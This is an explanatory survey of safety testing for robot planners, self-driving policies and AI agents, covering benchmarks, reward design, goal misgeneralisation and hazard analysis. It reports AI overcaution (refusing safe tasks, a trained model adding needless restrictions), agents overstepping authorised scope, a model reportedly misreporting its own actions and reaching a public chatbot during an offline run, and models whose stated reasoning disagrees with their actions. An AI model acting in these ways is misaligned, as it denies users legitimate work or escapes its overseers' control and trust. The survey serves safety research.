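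Researchers usually test language-model planners in simulated homes. In IS-Bench, the model receives an instruction, pictures from five cameras, a list of objects it can handle and a record of its earlier actions. It picks the next action from 18 skills, such as "open" and "place on top". In CAPSafe, the model receives a complete written description of the scene and writes out the whole plan. A language model can write a plan without checking it against explicit preconditions, so developers who want that check have to add a validator.

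### Refusing an order and noticing a danger

*Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) criticises existing safeguards for treating safety as refusing tasks, when the robot often needs to resolve a hazard instead. A robot should refuse a request to microwave eggs, but refusing to cook a potato would be useless. It should cook the potato and turn off the burner.

SafeAgentBench tests both abilities. Its 750 tasks include 300 explicit hazardous instructions, 300 similar but safe ones, 100 hazardous tasks at varying levels of abstraction, and 50 long tasks in which a danger arises along the way. Yin and colleagues ran nine robot-planning designs, mainly with GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The most cautious design refused only 10% of the explicit hazardous instructions.

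Some designs rarely completed a hazardous task, but mostly because they planned poorly. Yin and colleagues separated incompetence from caution by comparing success rates on safe and hazardous tasks of similar difficulty. If a robot succeeds at 70% of the safe tasks it accepts and 50% of the hazardous ones, they attribute the 20-percentage-point difference to deliberate failure. Refusals and deliberate failures together stayed below 23% for every design.

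The best design on the long tasks had a memory module. It completed 70% of them safely and 11% unsafely, and failed to finish the rest. Yin and colleagues also tried a filter in which GPT-4 inspected each planned step and halted the robot if the step seemed unsafe. The filter stopped many safe tasks and made almost no difference on the long ones. This may be because the individual steps can be harmless, like watering the plant in the burner example. *EMBGuard* (2026) trains a dedicated model to judge each proposed action against the hazards in view. This could stop a robot from microwaving a metal spoon, but when a robot forgets a step, such a checker has no action to judge.

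The models in SafeAgentBench are now old. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, tested current ones on 1,092 single images and 540 sequences of two to eight images. For each task, the model has to choose a response:

- carry on
- refuse
- ask for missing information
- carry on under stated safety constraints
- recover from a failure without help (sequences only)
- call a human (sequences only).

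The model must also identify the risk and propose a suitable next action. A decision counts as fully correct only if every part is right. The table gives results for two of the strongest models.

| | Claude Opus 5.5, images | Claude Opus 5.5, sequences | GPT-6 Astra, images | GPT-6 Astra, sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct decisions | 56.1% | 61.5% | 55.8% | 57.2% |
| Carried on when it should have refused | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
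| Carried on when it should have refused, asked, added constraints or called a human | 4.6% | 3.4% | 6.5% | 7.0% |
| Did something else when it should have carried on | 49.2% | 42.1% | 41.7% | 26.3% |

The two models almost never went straight ahead with a harmful task. These figures are not directly comparable with the 10% refusal rate in SafeAgentBench because the two benchmarks use different tasks, but the change is too large to dismiss. The near-zero rates would not count a model that agreed to a harmful task "with precautions". Most of the remaining errors were choosing an unsuitable response to a legitimate task, misidentifying the risk or proposing a poor way to deal with it. The models were also often too cautious with safe tasks.

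Training can make this excessive caution worse. Cui and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on examples of safe decisions, which raised its rate of fully correct decisions on sequences from 13.1% to 27.4%. It no longer carried on in any sequence that called for refusal, a question, constraints or human help. But its rate of unnecessary restrictions also rose, from 47.4% to 71.9%, and it more often called for a human when the robot could have recovered by itself. The overall score alone does not show this change.

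EmbodiSafety uses AI-generated scenes and scores written answers rather than completed tasks, so it can't show how often a robot would cause harm. The models work from images, so some of their errors may also be errors of perception, and the benchmark can't show how many come from decision logic.

### Why naming a hazard is not enough

In CAPSafe, Farag and colleagues remove perception from the test by giving each model an accurate description of every object, including whether a plate is metal or a potato has gone off. They first ask the model whether a single action is safe, then ask it to plan a whole task. The planning scenes contain 12 potential hazards on average, and each task has at least one safe plan.

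Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, recognised 99.2% of the unsafe actions but also rejected 22.7% of the safe ones. It completed 78.19% of the longer tasks safely, while the other eight models each completed less than 65% safely. These models are older than the ones in EmbodiSafety, so current models may do better.

Part of the gap arises because long plans contain many hazards, so a planner that scores high on single actions can still have frequent accidents. If a planner had a 98% chance of avoiding each of 12 independent hazards, it would avoid all of them only 0.98¹² ≈ 78% of the time. At 90% per hazard, the figure would be 28%. This calculation does not explain the scores exactly, because real hazards are not independent and CAPSafe also counts unfinished tasks as failures.

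The two tests also measure different abilities. A question about one action draws the model's attention to that action, but a planner has to notice the hazard without a prompt, choose a remedy and put it in the right place in the sequence. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a benchmark that scores perception, planning and execution separately, and reports that many robots perceived hazards but did not plan around them.

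On IS-Bench, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely. It met 81.5% of the safety conditions that applied after a risky action, such as turning off a stove after using it, but only 16.7% of those that applied before one. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can work out what to do afterwards from the record of its own actions, whereas precautions depend more on examining the scene. When they gave GPT-4o the exact safety conditions in advance, it met 91.2% of them and completed 67.5% of the tasks safely.

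Lu and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is failing to perceive and recognise risks. The CAPSafe results suggest that better perception would solve only part of this problem, because the models in that test already had the relevant facts. A model can have "material: metal" in its description of a spoon and still fail at risk assessment by not treating the spoon as a hazard in a microwave.

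Prompting a model to think about safety first has mixed results. In IS-Bench, such a prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's safe completion rate from 42.5% to 52.5%. GPT-4o's safe completion rate stayed at 33.8%, while its overall completion rate fell from 81.3% to 53.8%.

A model may recognise a hazard but still propose an inadequate response. In EmbodiSafety, GPT-6 Astra's proposed handling was inadequate in 27.1% of the sequences where it recognised that a task needed safety constraints and correctly identified the risk.

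Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks show a similar gap. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the original version, which tested models on everyday safety, and also used AI to draft written rules for robots. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which contains 319 written scenarios based on US hospital injury reports, 287 generated videos and 164 images paired with a physical limit on the robot.

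In one written scenario, a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth, and the proposed action is to tell her. The model must name the likely injury, which is poisoning, and judge whether the action would remove the risk, reduce it, increase it or have no effect. The three leading models of 2025 averaged 92.3% on naming the injury. Planning depends on judging the effects of actions, and the best score on that task was 74%.

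In the image tests, a robot might have a rule that it cannot lift anything over 20 kilograms, and the model must point to the objects the robot can safely lift. Models broke such limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Some of these errors may come from poor estimates of weight or shape from a picture. In the video tests, the model must identify the last moment when a robot could have prevented an injury, which is similar to the drone's point of no return. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within half a second of the human raters' answer in 56% of videos.

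The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests how the planner supervises other software. According to Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026), it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when unsure. Google DeepMind's announcement gives no scores. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 stops a humanoid robot when a person comes near and resumes only when the area is clear, but this is the developer's own claim.

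### Limits on scope

A robot's plan can be physically safe and still include actions the robot isn't permitted to take. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in service, points out that ASIMOV-Agentic does not determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site. For example, a cleaning robot might be able to open a hospital's medicine store safely but not be permitted to enter it.

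Software agents, which use language models to carry out tasks on computers, have the same problem. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space by deleting old log files. The agent deletes the logs, finds that the disk is still nearly full, and also deletes a colleague's old backup. The agent is right about the backup's age and size and has the technical access to delete it, but the user authorised it to delete only logs.

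In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back (Rai, 2026). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model also sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model used external tools when doing so was unsafe. OpenAI's concerns came from internal tests, and the press reports give no figures for how often the model did these things.

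Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation. So a newer model does not necessarily stay within its limits better than an older one.

Part of the difficulty is that persistence is useful, since an agent that gives up at every obstacle stays within its permitted scope but does little work. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles.

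A scope check can resolve some of this conflict by comparing each planned step with a list of the actions, files and tools that the user or employer allows for the task. In the disk example, "delete a log file" passes, but "delete a backup" needs approval. The agent can be as persistent as necessary while it stays within the list. The checker has to be separate from the agent and keep its own record of the agent's actions, because the agent might misreport them.

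The check also has to come before any step that nobody can undo. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model reached a public chatbot during a training run that was supposed to be offline. Mint reports that monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Such an alert can limit further damage, but it would come too late to save a deleted backup. The agent therefore needs approval before it deletes the only copy of a file, just as the drone has to check its battery before it starts the survey.

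## Decisions learned from data or rewards

A scope check compares an agent's steps with a written list, but a trained policy has no written decision rule to check. The policy can learn a wrong rule that still scores well on the rewards or example data used in training, and it will then act on that rule even when its inputs are accurate.

### What a reward makes worthwhile

In reinforcement learning, a policy tries out actions, usually in simulation, and training adjusts it to earn more reward. Suppose a completed trip earns 10, a crash costs 100 and staying parked earns 0. If a share c of trips ends in a crash, the average reward for driving is:

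10(1 − c) − 100c = 10 − 110c

The average reward is positive when the crash rate c is below 10/110, or one trip in 11. A policy that crashes on one trip in 20 earns an average of 4.5, so it scores higher than a parked car.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) checked the reward functions used in published research. It reviewed 19 papers and studied ten closely, mostly by corresponding with the researchers. For nine of the ten, it could compare the scores for a car that stays parked and a car that crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher.

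They also converted each break-even point into a distance. If p is the probability of success at which driving and parking score the same, then:

distance per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

The 0.5 represents the half trip before the crash. In the example above, p is 10/11, so the reward allows one crash per 10.5 trip lengths, or every 105 kilometres if trips are 10 kilometres long. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would allow 2,000 times the crash rate roughly estimated for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The rewards came from research projects, including one on a racing game, so the figures do not describe commercial robotaxis.

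To tolerate only one crash per million kilometres, the example reward would need a crash penalty of about 1 million. But a new policy crashes often, so with a penalty that large it may learn never to move. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that policies trained on rewards containing only a collision penalty ended up at nearly zero speed. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty to its true value as the driving improves.

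Many rewards also contain hints about how to drive. Of the 19 papers, 13 rewarded behaviour such as staying in the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Engineers often find such side effects by trial and error. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward until the policy looked satisfactory, but that is weak evidence of how the policy will behave in scenes they did not try. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also adjusted its reward by trial and error. It first rewarded every second in motion, then rewarded high speed instead because the car was too cautious.

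With some recent reward functions, a policy can crash often and still earn a positive average reward. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) gives a policy up to 1 for progress without a collision and −1 for a collision. A parked car earns 0, so driving can earn more on average as long as fewer than half of trips end in a crash. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Counting only those two figures, the average reward stays positive until 62.5% of trips (25/40) end in such a collision.

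The trained policies may drive much more safely than these sums suggest, because CorrectionPlanner starts from a policy trained on expert driving and the other reward has further terms for speed, progress and comfort. Still, the sums show which behaviour stronger optimisation would favour. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) adds a penalty based on the clearance between the car and other objects, so the policy loses reward for a close pass even without a collision.

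### Copying the wrong cue

Engineers can avoid writing a reward by training a policy to imitate an expert. In behavioural cloning, the simplest method, the policy learns to predict the expert's action from recordings of what the expert saw. The policy can learn the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, from which a policy can learn to brake only when the light is on.

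A policy trained to imitate recorded driving can learn the wrong cue for braking if its camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on when the car brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the policy can achieve a low error by braking whenever the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the policy doesn't brake, even for a pedestrian who is clearly visible in the image. If engineers mask the dashboard, the policy drives better despite having less information, because it has to use the pedestrian as its cue.

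De Haan and colleagues tested this effect on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They gave some policies the expert's previous action as an extra input, shown in the games as a small number on the screen, and trained others without it. Both groups predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings held back from training. But the policies with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they had lower prediction error but played worse.

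The paper also cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without a record of the car's past path.

| | With past path | Without past path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-back recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

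The collision figures varied widely, but all three driving measures favour the policy with less information.

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could use or ignore any combination of its inputs, then ran different combinations in the environment to find out which inputs mattered. On the two control tasks, this method identified the true causes within tens of trials. It would be harder to use on a road, where each trial could put a policy that relies on the wrong inputs in control of a vehicle. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) instead varies the state in which a task starts, which helps to identify misleading inputs without querying the expert again.

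Later work focused on one widespread misleading cue, the policy's own recent behaviour. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies policies that receive a history of observations and learn to repeat their last action. This usually works, because an expert who is braking now was probably braking a tenth of a second ago, but it fails when the action has to change. Removing the cue may not be enough. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of fast drone flight, the policy copied its last velocity command, and when the researchers withheld that command, it relied on the drone's measured velocity instead. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) describes such shortcuts as an open problem in driving, where policies can get competitive scores using only the car's motion and navigation instructions.

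### Small errors that add up

A policy can learn the right cues and still drift into situations that its training data do not cover. A car travelling at 15 metres per second with its heading off by half a degree will be about 0.65 metres to one side of its intended path after five seconds. Expert drivers seldom drift that far, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to steer back. The policy may then steer less accurately, which takes the car further from the situations in the data.

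Suppose a policy makes an error with probability ε at each step and never recovers from its first error. Over a run of T steps, it spends about εT²/2 steps off course on average, provided εT is small. If ε is 0.001, this is about 1.25 steps in a run of 50 and 5 steps in a run of 100, so doubling the run quadruples the time off course. If the policy always recovered after one step, it would average 0.05 and 0.1 steps off course.

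Recordings of good driving therefore need to include recoveries. In DAgger, a standard method, the policy acts, an expert specifies what it should have done in the situations it reached, and those answers are added to the training data. In Aero-VPA, the answers come from a planner that has information the drone lacks. The planner also takes control when a safety check fails, because the drone could otherwise crash while learning from its mistakes.

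### The right skills and the wrong goal

An agent trained with a correct reward can still learn to pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, but it generally ignored the coin.

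This is called goal misgeneralisation. The policy keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. It differs from reward misdesign, where a policy earns a high reward despite behaving badly. The agent that ran past the coin earned a low reward, and its reward function was correct.

Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in other games:

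- An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials.
- An agent earned a reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, it collected keys it didn't need before opening the last chests.

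It is hard to tell from behaviour exactly which goal a policy has learned. The CoinRun agent had one component that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. The component that chose actions had apparently learned to move right, while the one that estimated reward had learned to value the wall.

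More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last 20% of each level, and the agent then found coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that picked up the intended goal by continuing to learn on the new levels without any reward information.

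These remedies are easier to apply when engineers know which coincidence to break. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies training that does not require this knowledge. Suppose the intended and mistaken goals require different actions in only 1% of training levels, and the maximum reward in each level is 1. A policy that pursues the mistaken goal and earns nothing in those levels can still average 0.99. If training can stop at any policy whose average reward is within 0.01 of the best, it can stop at this one.

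Their alternative measures regret, the difference between what a policy earns in a level and what the best policy would earn there. A second program searches for levels with high regret. The policy above has a regret of 1 in the levels where the goals differ, so the program selects those levels and training on them corrects the policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy with nearly the lowest possible worst-case regret cannot misgeneralise in this way. In their grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods did better than ordinary training but sometimes failed. The proof assumes that engineers can simulate the rare situations and that the reward is correct in them.

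These experiments used simple games, so they cannot show how often the problem occurs in vehicles or robots. If recipients always stood at the end of a corridor during training, a delivery robot might skilfully carry a parcel past someone waiting halfway along. Engineers would then have to find out whether the robot's network had detected the person. It is similarly unclear whether the network in the CoinRun experiments recognised the coin on the screen.

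### Separating seeing from deciding inside one network

The same doubt applies to end-to-end driving models, including vision-language-action (VLA) models. Many VLA models write out their reasoning before they produce a path. Engineers can't test an end-to-end model's decision logic by supplying a perfect world model, because the network has no separate world model to replace. But they can examine the network's internal activations, change one object in the scene, or intervene in how the network generates a path.

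Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, did all three with NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo-1.5. They built pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except that one contained a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the obstacle from the network's activations. The probe's area under the curve was 0.998, which means it would score a randomly chosen scene with an obstacle higher than one without 99.8% of the time.

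Yet 58.1% of the model's planned paths ran into the space the obstacle occupied. Letting the model replan as it approached did not solve the problem. In 24 reconstructions of real drives, adding a stationary vehicle raised the share of runs with a frontal collision from about one in four to about four in five. Braking at 0.35 to 1.4 metres per second squared, about as gently as at the roundabout, would have been enough to stop.

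In another test, the vehicle ahead stopped, and the car could avoid it only by braking. The car slowed by about 2 metres per second on average but still hit the other vehicle in 13 of 24 scenes.

The model's planned speed depended mainly on the vehicle's recent motion. Removing the record of that motion changed the planned driving distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. This resembles the copycat problem, but the experiment does not establish how the dependence arose in training.

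To test whether the model could brake properly, Cercola and colleagues gave its path generator the exact position of the obstacle and penalised paths that went beyond a safe stopping point, without retraining the network. The share of paths that ran into the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%, and collisions in the 24 braking scenes fell from 13 to zero. The remaining 14.5% all occurred with the obstacle 8 metres away, where some vehicles left no room to stop.

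The network therefore contained information about the obstacle and could generate a safe path, but the information had too little effect on the path. A probe shows that information is present but doesn't show that the rest of the network can use it. If perception includes passing on a hazard in a usable form, perception is still partly at fault. All the hazards were simulated, so the collision rates do not predict rates on real roads.

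Another driving model, Senna, chose to slow down or stop in 12% of scenes with a stopped vehicle ahead and 12% of scenes without one, although the text it generated often mentioned the vehicle when there was one.

### When the stated reason and the action disagree

A model's written reasoning may not describe its decisions, although it looks like an easier way to inspect them. When Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped vehicle sideways, the share of Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

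*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) compared the direction a model states in its text with the direction of its path. Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. The path of another model, AutoVLA, matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes from a different dataset. The measure is crude, because a car that moves slightly right within its lane can still end up further left if the road bends left.

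Even when a model's stated reasoning matches its action, the reasoning may not control the action. Manalu and colleagues also edited the reasoning and fed it back into the models. Replacing AutoVLA's stated decision with its opposite moved the path by an average of only 0.016 metres more than a harmless rewording did. Deleting the text moved it by 0.45 metres more. AutoVLA also receives driving instructions, so its text and path may agree because both follow them.

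The edits had more effect on Alpamayo-1.5, but changing the meaning of its reasoning moved the path less than a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found no measurable effect for the same model. Instructions to brake hard, turn or accelerate produced nearly identical paths as long as the model had either camera images or its motion history.

When the researchers removed an object that a model had named in its reasoning, the new reasoning no longer mentioned it. The reasoning therefore depended on the scene, but the new path did not always match the new reasoning.

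*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on rare situations such as accidents and road closures. Depending on the model, at least one stated steering or acceleration action differed from the planned path in 50% to 97% of the scenarios. Requiring every stated action to match the path is a stricter test than comparing left with right, and AutoVLA passed it in only 28.6% of scenarios.

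For most models, the text described the better action. Wagner and colleagues extracted the stated actions and turned them into paths using a simple model of vehicle motion. This improved the planning scores of eight of the ten models but lowered those of Alpamayo-1.5 and its successor, Alpamayo 2, the two best planners in the test. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would therefore overrate the decisions of some models and underrate those of others.

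### The case for end-to-end training

Engineers who design a world model must decide in advance which facts it will contain. If they leave out the mass of a box or the smoke from a burning vehicle, the planner can't use that information. An end-to-end network can use any pattern in the images that improves its driving, and training can improve the whole system at once. The network also doesn't need a separate rule for every rare event.

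Wagner and colleagues argue that decisions in rare situations, not perception, are now the main obstacle for self-driving cars. On their ten-point scale, three driving models that reason scored between 3.91 and 5.06, while two older end-to-end models that do not reason scored 3.29 and 3.52. A fourth model that reasons, AutoVLA, scored 3.13, below both older models. These results give some support to adding reasoning. They can't show that end-to-end training is better than separating perception from planning, because the comparison did not include a system that separates them.

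The main objection is that nobody can validate decision logic they can't isolate. Supporters can reply that engineers can still test the whole system's behaviour, and that modular systems need such tests too because faults arise between their parts. The obstacle experiments also show that researchers can trace a bad decision without a separate world model. Developers can also restore some of the missing structure, as Waymo does with explicit objects and a separate checking layer. Wagner and colleagues favour designs in which a language model chooses an action and conventional software carries it out, so that engineers can assess the stated action directly.

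The reply is less convincing when the system meets conditions unlike those in the tests. Cercola and colleagues replaced the exact obstacle position in their braking method with an estimate from the network's activations. At new sites in the same simulator, the method with estimated positions reduced the share of paths that hit the obstacle from 65.0% to 11.7%, close to the 6.0% achieved with exact positions. In a second simulator with different-looking images, it no longer detected hazards reliably. Adjusting it to the new images improved vehicle detection, but it still had difficulty distinguishing a stopped car blocking the lane from a moving car ahead.

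## Finding hazardous decisions before the system is built

NVIDIA had to train Alpamayo-1.5 before researchers could measure how often it drove at an obstacle. Engineers can start looking for hazardous decisions earlier, when a system exists only as a description of its tasks and surroundings. Repairs are cheaper at this stage, and engineers can use the hazards they find to decide what to test later.

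### The five steps of Decision Safety Analysis

Osborne and colleagues developed Decision Safety Analysis because most earlier research on autonomous decision-making took for granted that engineers already knew which behaviour was safe. Their method has five steps:

1. Identify the relevant environment variables, which are the features of the surroundings that could affect the decision. For a shuttle bus about to enter a roundabout, a cyclist on the right is relevant, but a pedestrian on the footpath 20 metres behind is not.
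2. Identify the decision points and the options at each one. Like the car in the earlier example, the shuttle can either enter or stop and wait. Analysts draw the decision points on a flow diagram, which also shows where the system needs a fact about its surroundings.
3. Enumerate the combinations of each option with the real state of the surroundings and the state the system believes in.
4. Work out the outcome of each combination in the real world.
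5. Define mitigations for the hazardous outcomes. A mitigation can be a design change, such as adding a different type of sensor, or a safety requirement for the sensors, the decision logic or the building.

### A robot that knows about the corner

In the delivery-robot scene described earlier, a robot approaches a blind corner with a stationary object in its path. The robot has four options, and the corner may independently be present or absent in reality and in the robot's world model. This gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, of which the published table lists 14.

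| Option | Corner exists, robot knows | Corner exists, robot doesn't know | No corner, robot believes there is one | No corner, robot knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Continue at current speed** | Hazardous: collision | Hazardous | Safe, but only because of a planning bug | Correct |
| **Continue at reduced speed** | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Safe, but only because of a planning bug | Safe, but only because of a planning bug |
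| **Take another route at current speed** | Correct | Safe, but based on a wrong belief | Safe, but only because of a planning bug | Not listed |
| **Stop and wait** | Safe but inefficient | Safe but inefficient | Possibly unsafe: sudden stop | Not listed |

The first column contains the decision errors. The robot knows about the corner, but continuing at its current speed leads to a collision. For this combination, Osborne and colleagues require the robot to take blind corners into account when it plans a route, slow to 0.25 metres per second when it approaches one, and give a visible and audible warning. These requirements concern what the robot does with its knowledge, and none calls for better sensors. When the robot doesn't know about the corner, the mitigations include making it aware of blind corners and having the building's management system enforce lower speeds near them.

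The table still classes slowing down as hazardous because the robot may not slow down enough to avoid a collision. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the robot normally travels at 1 metre per second, brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared, and can see the object only from 20 centimetres away. At speed v, it needs v²/(2 × 0.5) metres to stop, which is 1 metre at full speed and 25 centimetres at half speed. At half speed it still hits the object, though more gently. At 0.25 metres per second it needs about 6 centimetres and stops in time. A requirement to "slow down" would permit the collision at half speed, so the requirement has to specify a maximum speed.

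The table is also limited because it uses a single true-or-false value for two facts, the presence of the corner and the presence of the object. In the last column, continuing at full speed can be correct only if the object is absent as well. The first column doesn't show whether the robot has detected the object or only the corner. Both cases are decision errors, because the robot drives either at an object it has detected or at full speed into a space it has identified as out of view. But the two errors may need different fixes, and analysts would need 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations to separate them.

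Some of the labels are also debatable. If the robot slows down for a corner that doesn't exist, it is following the requirement to slow down at corners, so the fault is in its world model, not its planning.

The label "safe but inefficient" for stopping is also questionable. In a similar table in York's current guidance, for a robot with an object in its path, Hawkins and colleagues mark stopping as a possible obstruction hazard. They also recommend considering what could make an outcome worse. A robot that correctly slows down for a person may still hit them if the floor is wet, and an impact that bruises an adult could break a child's bones.

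### Comparison with a full HAZOP

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is an older method in which analysts combine parts of a system with guide words that describe deviations. Engineers developed it for chemical plants, where "no" and "flow" might prompt them to ask what happens if a pipe delivers nothing. Hawkins, in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, reports one set of guide words for the planning functions of a self-driving vehicle. Applied to the roundabout, they suggest the following faults:

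- "Not relevant": the planner brakes for a pedestrian who is walking away from the road.
- "Relevant object not": the planner leaves the cyclist out of its calculation, although she is in the world model.
- "Conflicting": one part of the planner chooses to wait while another chooses to enter.
- "Physically not possible": the planner chooses a path that requires the vehicle to brake harder than its tyres allow.

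Osborne and colleagues use a targeted HAZOP in the last step of their method. They apply guide words only to the points in the flow diagram that could contribute to a hazardous decision, and leave out combinations that would only cause inefficiency. For the delivery robots, the whole method produced 32 safety requirements, three for the building's management system and 29 for the robots.

They then did a full HAZOP of the same task, applying guide words to every logical point in the diagrams. The analysis ran to 834 lines and was very time-consuming, but it produced no further requirements for the robots.

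The result suggests that analysts can skip much of a full HAZOP without losing requirements. It is weaker evidence that the 32 requirements are complete, because both analyses used the same diagrams. Both would probably have missed a wet floor or a glass door if the diagrams had left it out. The researchers also assessed their own method, on one type of robot in a building they could control. They do not claim that it works as well elsewhere, and they stress that it depends on a complete description of the operating environment.

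The paper also leaves the analysis of consecutive decisions to future work. A table for one decision would not reveal the problem in the earlier drone example, where flying to the site and surveying it were each reasonable but together left too little battery for the return.

### Unsafe control actions

A car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the device, and the disabled cars blocked the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived. The device detected the movement correctly, but its rule did not allow for ferries. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses this case to show that a system can go wrong without any component failing.

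Analysts can look for such problems using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats a system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. They first list the losses and hazards they want to prevent and draw a diagram of the controllers. Then they look for commands that would be unsafe in some situation. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds of unsafe control action, which the table applies to the shuttle with a cyclist approaching from the right.

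| Kind of unsafe control action | Example at the roundabout |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that is needed | The shuttle does not brake for the give-way line. |
| The controller gives a command that causes a hazard | The shuttle enters in front of the cyclist. |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The shuttle brakes too late to stop at the line. |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The shuttle releases its brakes before the cyclist has passed. |

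Analysts describe each unsafe action in terms of the actual situation, not the system's belief about it, as in York's method. They would write "the shuttle enters while a cyclist is approaching from the right", not "the shuttle enters because it believes the roundabout is empty". They can then reverse the statement to get a constraint on the controller, which is that the shuttle must not enter while a cyclist is approaching from the right. A usable rule also needs distances and times, such as those in formal rules for safe driving.

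The analysts look for causes only after that. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) divides a controller into a process model, which contains its beliefs, and a control algorithm, which chooses an action based on them. If the shuttle enters because it did not detect the cyclist, its process model is flawed. The Mars Polar Lander's software also had a flawed process model when it mistook false signals from the landing-leg sensors for a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

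If the shuttle registers the cyclist correctly and still enters, analysts should examine the control algorithm. Leveson and Thomas list three ways it can be inadequate. Suppose the cyclist is 12 metres from the crossing point and will reach it in three seconds.

- The software does not follow its specification. The shuttle should wait for anyone less than five seconds away, but a programmer wrote "five metres" by mistake. The cyclist is 12 metres away, so the shuttle enters.
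- The specification is wrong. It tells the shuttle to wait only for people less than two seconds away, and the software follows it exactly.
- The algorithm becomes inadequate after something else changes. A two-second threshold was enough for a light shuttle that crossed in under two seconds, but a heavier model needs four.

Waymo's school-bus recall resembles the last of these, because the ranking of two rules became dangerous after the company changed its prediction software.

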